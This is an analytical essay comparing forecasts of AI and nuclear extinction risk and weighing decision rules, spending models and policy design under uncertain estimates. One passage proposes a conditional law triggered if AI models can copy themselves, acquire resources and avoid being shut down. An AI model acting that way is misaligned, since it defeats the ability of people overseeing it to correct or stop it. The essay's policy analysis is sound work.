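Both groups rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction by 2100 but disagree about second place. Toby Ord's figures, included for comparison, cover existential catastrophe over a century.

| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Specialists in each risk | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Ord | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

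Superforecasters rated nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, while Ord rated nuclear war about a thirtieth as likely. The biological experts' 1% estimate comes from only seven people, so its place in the order is uncertain. Superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance, both lower than their estimates for AI and nuclear war.

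The ranking also depends on how people classify a disaster with more than one cause. In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 major threats to health over the next 75 years. UA.News' *ШІ та ядерна війна можуть призвести до вимирання людства до 2100 року* reports that the commission considered two of them, the malicious use of AI and nuclear war, capable of causing extinction, but thought both unlikely. The commission counts biological weapons made with AI as malicious use of AI. If such weapons are the main danger from engineered pathogens, counting them this way moves AI up the ranking even though the expected number of deaths stays the same.

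### How old the order is

These forecasts date from October 2022, and the ranking for 2030 is probably the most outdated. It rested on the expectation that dangerous AI was still far off. The median superforecaster expected a broadly capable AI system in 2060, and the median expert in 2046.

A survey after the tournament asked 78 of the superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world just as deeply. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Anyone who now expects AGI sooner than they did in 2022 therefore has a reason to rank AI higher, especially for the earlier dates.

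A moderate rise in the superforecasters' AI estimate, from 2.13% to just over 4%, would reverse their ranking for catastrophe by 2100. Astral Codex Ten calculated that their estimate would reach about 5% if it rose in the same proportion as Metaculus's did between 2022 and 2023. However, the few participants whom the institute asked again mostly kept their answers.

### Where the forecasts cross

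Medians conceal the people at either end, and at the low end the order is different. These figures, which Grilo calculated from the forecasts of all participants, are annual risks of extinction up to 2100, without the answers of zero:

| | AI | Nuclear war | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.0000090% | Nuclear war, by a factor of 7 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | AI, by a factor of 10 |
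| 95th percentile | 0.593% | 0.0517% | AI, by a factor of 11 |

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of the forecasts all put AI first, by factors of about six, ten and six.

A very optimistic forecast is thus higher for nuclear war than for AI. This makes sense if the most optimistic people doubt that dangerous AI will ever exist, because nuclear weapons already do. The two sets of forecasts must cross between the 5th percentile and the median. If the gap between them changes smoothly, they cross about a fifth of the way up.

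The percentiles don't show how any participant ranked AI against nuclear war, because the person at the 5th percentile for AI may not be the person at the 5th percentile for nuclear war. We therefore can't conclude from them that a fifth of the participants put nuclear war first.

### Each person's own order

The same medians can go with opposite majorities. In this invented example, Ann, Ben and Cara have fixed forecasts for AI, and we assign them the same three nuclear forecasts in two different ways:

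| | AI | Nuclear war, first version | Nuclear war, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ben | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Cara | 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Median | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first version, Ben and Cara both put AI first. In the second, only Cara does, although the medians haven't changed. To find out how many people think AI is the greater danger, we have to compare each person's AI forecast with their other forecasts.

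The tournament was more like the first version, because each person's forecasts of different risks tended to be high or low together. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics about AI generally see the world as more resilient to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Someone who is too gloomy about every risk will overestimate each one but may still rank them correctly, because the same error affects all their forecasts.

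We can estimate how much steadier this makes the order. If we treat the forecasts as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, Grilo's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war. Let r be the correlation between people's two forecasts. The standard deviation of the ratio between them, again in orders of magnitude, is

√(1.7² + 1.1² − 2 × r × 1.7 × 1.1)

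This is smaller than the 1.7 for AI alone whenever r is above about 0.33. The institute describes the correlations between risks as high. If r were 0.8, the 95th percentile of the ratio would be roughly 3,000 times the 5th, compared with 489,000 times for the AI forecasts. People would then agree far more closely on how the two risks compare than on how large the AI risk is, though some would still put nuclear war first.

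Grilo's figures treat each risk separately, but we can use them to estimate the share of participants who put AI first. If everyone ranked the same in both lists of forecasts, the share would be about 80%, because AI is higher everywhere above the crossing point. If people's two forecasts were unrelated, the share would be the chance that a randomly chosen AI forecast is higher than a randomly chosen nuclear one, which is about 65% using curves fitted to the percentiles. The real correlation lies between these cases, so **probably between two-thirds and four-fifths of the participants put AI ahead of nuclear war for extinction by 2100**. The individual forecasts are public, so a researcher could count the exact share.

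That share may be too high because some skeptics didn't take part. Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined because they didn't think these risks were serious and preferred to read books or do crossword puzzles. Their forecasts would probably have been very low, in the range where nuclear war tends to rank above AI. On the other hand, he thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

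The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel provides more direct evidence of how individuals rank catastrophic risks. Anyone who attributes more than half of the total risk to AI must rank it first. The median expert's share for AI was about two-thirds if AI advances rapidly, so at least half of those experts put AI first in that scenario. The share for slow progress was 30%, which is too low to determine the ranking because another risk could have a share of 40% or of 10%.

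### What the public puts first

People polled in 2023 ranked the threats very differently. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 42% chose nuclear war while 4% chose AI. In a YouGov poll the same year, 70% thought nuclear war was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, compared with 44% for AI. AI came seventh of nine threats, behind asteroids.

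Neither question had a deadline, which should raise AI's ranking if people expect it to become dangerous only in the distant future. But the public still ranked nuclear war far above AI. Respondents may have chosen the danger they had heard most about, since many had lived through the Cold War and ChatGPT was only a few months old.

The format of the question also matters. The college graduates the institute surveyed alongside the tournament gave percentages instead of choosing from a list, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both AI and nuclear war. People who answer in round numbers can easily give two risks the same figure even if they would readily choose one as the greater risk.

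Americans have since become used to warnings about AI. Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса* reports on a September 2026 poll of 2,100 adults. In it, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. The reported results don't include nuclear war, so they can't show whether the public now considers AI the greater risk.

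### The optimizer's curse

AI could rank first simply because estimates of its risk contain the largest errors. When we rank options by uncertain estimates, the top option is likely to be there partly because its estimate is too high. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. A company that awards a contract to the lowest bidder has a similar problem, because the lowest bid often comes from the builder who most underestimated the costs.

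Suppose ten risks each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. For nine of them, the estimate has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. For the tenth, the typical error is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. The tenth risk would then rank first about 25% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten typical errors were equal. When it does rank first, its estimate is typically about 70 times too high.

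The effect requires at least three risks. With only two risks of equal true probability, each would rank first half the time, however large the errors, because the less certain estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But even with two risks, we should trust a high estimate less when its typical error is large.

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards a *prior*, the value we would have expected before seeing the estimate. An estimate with a larger typical error moves further. If s is the standard deviation of the prior and n is the typical error of the estimate, both in orders of magnitude, then

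corrected value = prior + (estimate − prior) × s² / (s² + n²)

Here is an invented example on a log₁₀ scale, where −2 means 1% and −4 means 0.01%. Before seeing any estimates, we expect each risk to be about −4, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates AI at −2 with a typical error of 1.5, and nuclear war at −3 with a typical error of 0.7. The corrected values are

AI: −4 + 2 × 1 / (1 + 2.25) = −3.38

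Nuclear war: −4 + 1 × 1 / (1 + 0.49) = −3.33

The estimate for AI began ten times as high as the one for nuclear war, but after correction it is slightly lower. The corrected medians are 0.041% for AI and 0.047% for nuclear war. There is a 48% chance that AI is really the greater risk.

The mean probabilities give the opposite order. After the correction we are still unsure of both values, with a standard deviation of 0.83 for AI and 0.57 for nuclear war. On a logarithmic scale, an error upwards adds much more probability than an equal error downwards removes, so greater uncertainty raises the mean:

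log₁₀(mean) = corrected value + 1.15 × (remaining standard deviation)²

The mean risk is 0.26% for AI, more than twice the 0.11% for nuclear war. The difference comes from the worst cases. There is about a 5% chance that the risk from AI is above 1%, compared with about a 1% chance for nuclear war.

Which ranking to use depends on the decision. Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths, and who thinks both disasters would kill the same number of people, should compare the mean estimates.

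### What the example depends on

Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is:

| | Median, AI | Median, nuclear war | Mean, AI | Mean, nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.041% | 0.047% | 0.26% | 0.11% |
| AI estimate has a typical error of 1 | 0.10% | 0.047% | 0.38% | 0.11% |
| AI estimate has a typical error of 2.5 | 0.019% | 0.047% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
| Prior for AI is −3 | 0.20% | 0.047% | 1.3% | 0.11% |
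| Standard deviation of both priors is 0.5 | 0.016% | 0.022% | 0.029% | 0.034% |

The medians are almost tied. AI would rank first if its typical error were 1.4 instead of 1.5, or if its prior were 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

Which risk has the higher mean depends mostly on how wide the prior is. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior alone has a mean of 0.14%, which is above the corrected 0.11% for nuclear war. AI would therefore rank first by the mean even if the estimate of −2 were worthless. With a standard deviation of 0.5, we would be fairly confident from the start that neither risk was large, and nuclear war would rank first by both measures.

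The example also assumes that both risks deserve the same prior. The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent species. Anyone who accepts that comparison would choose a higher prior for AI than for nuclear war, and the correction would then do little to close the gap.

The typical errors assumed in the example, 1.5 orders of magnitude for AI and 0.7 for nuclear war, are just as debatable. They are nearly as large as the standard deviations among the tournament forecasts (1.7 and 1.1), but a group's median can be much more accurate than its members' forecasts. If the participants' errors were independent, the median's typical error would be only about 0.17 orders of magnitude for AI and 0.11 for nuclear war. Estimates of −2 and −3 would then hardly change, and the estimated probability for AI would still be nine times that for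 nuclear war.

The participants' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because many of them had read the same books and essays and they discussed the questions in teams. If most of them had accepted a mistaken argument, asking more people like them wouldn't have corrected the error. So the optimizer's curse is a serious objection to ranking AI first only if forecasters share large errors about AI, and the spread between their estimates can't show whether they do.

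## Choosing priorities when the estimates disagree

Even if AI is the most likely cause of human extinction, the next dollar might do more good if spent on preventing nuclear war. The benefit depends on the size of the risk and the fraction of it that the dollar removes. By the superforecasters' median estimates, extinction by 2100 is about five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war is then the better use of money if a given sum would remove more than five times as large a fraction of the nuclear risk as of the AI risk.

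### What the next dollar buys

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula for the share of income, s, that a society should spend on reducing a risk of extinction:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. US agencies value an American life at around $10 million, about 180 times a person's yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, multiplying these three numbers gives 1.8%, so the society should spend almost 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

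The value of life is the same whatever kills people, so a choice between two extinction risks depends on the size of each risk and how effectively spending reduces it. Jones has no data on effectiveness. In his simulations, the share of the risk that can be removed varies from 0 to 100%, and the fraction of that share that a year's national income would eliminate varies from 0 to 99%. The public lists of P(doom) don't include estimates of effectiveness, which a donor needs just as much.

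A programme's effectiveness may also depend on how large the risk is. Suppose a programme lowers the odds of extinction by 1%. This reduces the probability by about 0.25 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 0.01 points if it starts at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain would have as little reason to fund the programme as someone who thinks it very unlikely.

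### One case under four rules

Suppose the defensible estimates of extinction run from 0.01% to 50% for AI and from 0.1% to 1% for nuclear war. A fund has enough money to cut one of the two risks by a hundredth of its size. With eight billion people alive, these are the reductions in percentage points and the expected number of lives saved:

| | Fund work on AI | Fund work on nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
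| If the lowest estimate is right | 0.0001 points (8,000 lives) | 0.001 points (80,000 lives) |
| If the highest estimate is right | 0.5 points (40 million lives) | 0.01 points (800,000 lives) |

The fund's managers can't say how likely each estimate is to be right, which is the situation Knight called uncertainty. They could choose in several ways:

| Rule | Result for AI | Result for nuclear war | Choice |
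|---|---|---|---|
| Average the extremes and take the larger reduction | 0.25 points | 0.0055 points | AI |
| Minimise the worst expected loss | 50.5% total risk | 50.99% total risk | AI |
| Minimise the greatest possible regret | 0.0099 points | 0.499 points | AI |
| Secure the largest guaranteed reduction | 0.0001 points | 0.001 points | Nuclear war |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule about the worst expected loss its formal basis in 1989. People who follow it judge each option by the most unfavourable probabilities they consider possible. Here those are 50% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, whichever risk the fund tackles. (Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, but a correction wouldn't change the order.)

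Regret is the gap between what the fund achieved and what it could have achieved had it known the true risks. If it works on AI and the risks turn out to be 0.01% for AI and 1% for nuclear war, it has missed 0.0099 percentage points of risk reduction. If it works on nuclear war and the risks turn out to be 50% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, it has missed 0.499 percentage points, or about 40 million lives.

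The agreement between these three rules is weaker support for AI than it looks. Minimising regret favours AI when

highest nuclear − lowest AI < highest AI − lowest nuclear

Moving the lowest estimates to the other sides gives

lowest nuclear + highest nuclear < lowest AI + highest AI

This is the same comparison as averaging the extremes, so the two rules always agree in this case. All three results also depend on the 50% estimate. If the highest defensible estimate for AI were 1%, averaging and regret would both rank nuclear war first, and the worst expected losses would be equal.

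The choice of average can also change the ranking. The ordinary averages are 25% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war, a ratio of 45. The geometric means, which average the orders of magnitude, are 0.71% and 0.32%, a ratio of only 2.2. A nuclear programme three times as effective as the AI programme would rank above it using the geometric means, but far below it using the ordinary averages. The ordinary average is right for expected deaths if both extremes deserve equal weight, but few people would weight a 50% estimate and a 0.01% estimate exactly equally.

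### Wanting to make a difference

A fund that wants the largest guaranteed reduction in risk also plans for a worst case, but it is the case in which its money achieves least, not the one in which the world is in most danger. If the risk from AI is only 0.01%, humanity is fairly safe from AI, and money spent on reducing that risk does little. The fund therefore plans for AI being almost harmless, whereas one mainly concerned with preventing extinction plans for the case in which AI is most dangerous.

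A funder can reasonably want a guaranteed result, since a charity has to tell its donors what their money achieved and a minister has to defend spending to voters who think the danger is imaginary. The rule also denies extra influence to whoever gives the most frightening estimate, but it hands that influence to whoever gives the most reassuring one. If the lowest defensible estimate for AI were 0.2% instead of 0.01%, the fund would switch to AI.

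The main objection is that people who want to prevent deaths should care how many people die, regardless of who prevents the deaths. The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas make this argument in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024). They show that if many people are each cautious about their own impact, their combined result can be worse than if they had taken risks.

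Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If all of them choose the certain option, they save 1,000 people. If all of them gamble on unrelated projects, they save 10,000 on average, and the chance that they save more than 1,000 is 99.95%. This example only partly applies to AI, because the projects' chances of success are linked. If the risk from AI is tiny, everyone who worked on it achieved little.

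Another problem with the rule is that its result depends on the baseline. The guaranteed reduction is measured against doing nothing. If it is instead measured against the fund's current spending, a cautious manager with the same beliefs about both risks will leave the money wherever it already goes. Moving it from nuclear war to AI could make things worse by 0.0099 points, and moving it from AI to nuclear war could make things worse by 0.499 points.

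### Break-even probabilities

Many decisions don't require an exact probability. If a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a loss L, it pays for itself when the probability is above

p = C / (f × L)

This is the *break-even probability*. Suppose a measure removes a thousandth of the risk, and count only the lives of some 340 million Americans at $10 million each:

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 25%? |
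|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.3% | Yes | Yes |
| $100 billion | 2.9% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 29% | No | No |

People who put the risk at 1% and 25% disagree only about the $100 billion measure. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic in the adversarial collaboration who similarly saw no reason for a different policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both are far too high. Those figures are close to the two groups' medians for such an event. But the agreement covers only measures that are worthwhile even at 1%. Accepting a $10 billion programme at that level of risk is not a reason to accept a ban on advanced AI.

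The amount to spend can also change much less than the risk does. In the baseline version of Jones's spending model, the danger comes at the end of ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a year's national income would remove half of that half. The first dollar is worth spending if the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%. Jones gives the best share of national income to spend in each of the ten years for risks of 0.5% and 1%, and the other rows follow from the same equation:

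| Risk of extinction over the decade | Best share of national income |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.24% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 10% | about 40% |
| 25% | about 48% |

In this model, disputes about small probabilities matter most. As the risk per decade rises from the break-even of 0.24% to 1%, the best share of the economy to spend on reducing it goes from nothing to almost a sixth. A further 25-fold rise in risk, to 25%, only triples that share. The tournament superforecasters' median of 0.03% for extinction by 2050 is far below the break-even, while the AI experts' 1.1% works out at about 0.4% a decade, which is above it. The model leaves out future generations, and placing any value on them would lower the break-even.

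### How much risk to accept for the benefits of AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had earlier asked when a society should use dangerous AI at all. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone. An American values a year of life at about six years of consumption, so using AI for another year is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

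If the risk of extinction from AI is 1% a year, the best choice under the assumption about wealth most favourable to AI is to continue developing it for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. At 2% a year, the best choice is to stop immediately. So two people whose estimates differ by a factor of two can want opposite policies, while two people whose estimates are 3% and 30% a year would both stop.

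In Jones's more detailed model, people take a single risk when they start using AI. The break-even risk depends mainly on *risk aversion*, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling, so even infinite wealth can't compensate for a large chance of death.

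*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a similar question about AI that takes over the economy. In its model, such AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and a discount rate of 3% a year, building it is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, a slip for the 0.28% in its table and discussion.) The last row below shows the model's result recalculated with Jones's value of life.

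| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | Risk aversion 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | – |
| The same, with Jones's value of life | 59% | 16% | 7.8% | – |

The strict limits in the third row depend on an extreme assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. One year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 47,000 years at 2. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. Using his figure in their equations raises the limit at a risk aversion of 1.5 from 0.28% to 16%.

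Longer lives have an even larger effect in Jones's model, because their value doesn't run into the ceiling that limits the value of wealth. If AI halved the death rate and so doubled life expectancy to 200 years, people with a risk aversion of 2 should accept a 29% risk instead of 4.9%. The effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI extends lives. In a version of the model where AI brings infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it to about 90% if AI halves them.

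The break-even risk is thus as disputed as the risk itself. If the break-even risk is 4.9%, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk at 0.12%, should want to build the technology, and the concerned participants, who put it at 20%, should not. If the break-even risk is 29%, both groups should want to build it, and if it is 0.001%, neither should. Arguing about P(doom) may therefore be less useful than arguing about how much longer and better people would live if all went well.

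Growiec and Prettner also conclude that society should spend at least 10% of consumption every year on AI safety, even on the low estimate of 0.01% that they attribute to LeCun. That conclusion doesn't follow from his estimate. They calculate it for a 1% chance that AI is misaligned from the start and a 1% chance that it goes wrong later, after it has taken over. Together these amount to a risk of about 2%, or 200 times LeCun's figure. In their illustration of his view, they reach 0.01% mainly by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely.

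### Policies that hold across the range

Governments could avoid the dispute by choosing measures that are worthwhile whichever estimate is right. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such measures, which would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks would be an example, since hospitals and banks need them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and think forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending could help.

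A policy passes this test only if its other benefits cover its cost, because when the risk is negligible, the expected benefit of preventing extinction is close to zero. Costly policies whose main purpose is to prevent extinction can't pass, however high the risk may really be. The test therefore gives a veto to the person with the lowest estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify spending far more on prevention and considering measures as drastic as halting AI development. They reject such measures because they don't believe anyone can support the 1% estimate.

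Better cyber defences also pass the test one reader of the essay proposed, which is whether a measure helps if the risk is high, since they do some good at 50%. A government's decision to do nothing more fails that test, because if the risk is 50%, adopting only the measures it would have wanted anyway leaves nearly all of the danger in place.

Conditional policies can avoid part of this problem. A government could pass a law now that restricts the most capable models only if an independent body finds that they can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave such a finding about a 1% chance, so for them the law's expected cost is about a hundredth of the cost of the restrictions. The restrictions would also apply only once the sceptics were far more worried themselves. People who think the finding is likely would get a law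 they expect to take effect. However, the evidence may come too late for the restrictions to work.

### When more research is worth paying for

More research on the size of the risk is valuable if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a measure would remove the whole risk, at a cost as bad as a 5% chance of the disaster. A government considers two levels of risk equally likely, and a perfect study would reveal which is right:

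| Possible levels of risk | Choice without the study | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 20% | Act | 2.45 points |
| 10% or 30% | Act | 0 |
| 0.01% or 4% | Don't act | 0 |
| 4% or 6% | Either | 0.5 points |

In the top row, the average risk is 10.05%, so acting without the study gains 5.05 points. With the study, the government acts only if the risk is 20%, which gains 15 points half the time, or 7.5 on average. The study is worth the difference, 2.45 points. In the third row, the estimates differ by a factor of 400, but a study has no value because both are below the break-even. In the last row, the estimates barely differ, yet a study still has some value.

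The levels of 0.1% and 20% are close to the medians of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. A convinced sceptic or pessimist would think the study a waste of money, because each already knows what to do, but it is valuable to an official who takes both of them seriously. So how much a society should pay for research depends more on how unsure the people in charge are than on how far apart the experts are.

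Real studies are far from perfect, as the search for cruxes showed. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who would move to 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on the answer to a fairly informative question. The concerned participant in their matching example would stay above 6% either way. If the break-even is 5%, neither answer would change either person's decision, so the research would have no practical value to them. If it is 2%, the sceptic's question becomes valuable, because the answer that moves them to 3.4% would persuade them to act.

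The questions that would change one group's estimate were mostly different from those that would change the other's, so a government that needs the support of both would have to pay for two research programmes. It might learn more by studying how much its measures reduce the risk. If a measure has no effect, both groups can agree to stop paying for it, even if one still puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 20%.
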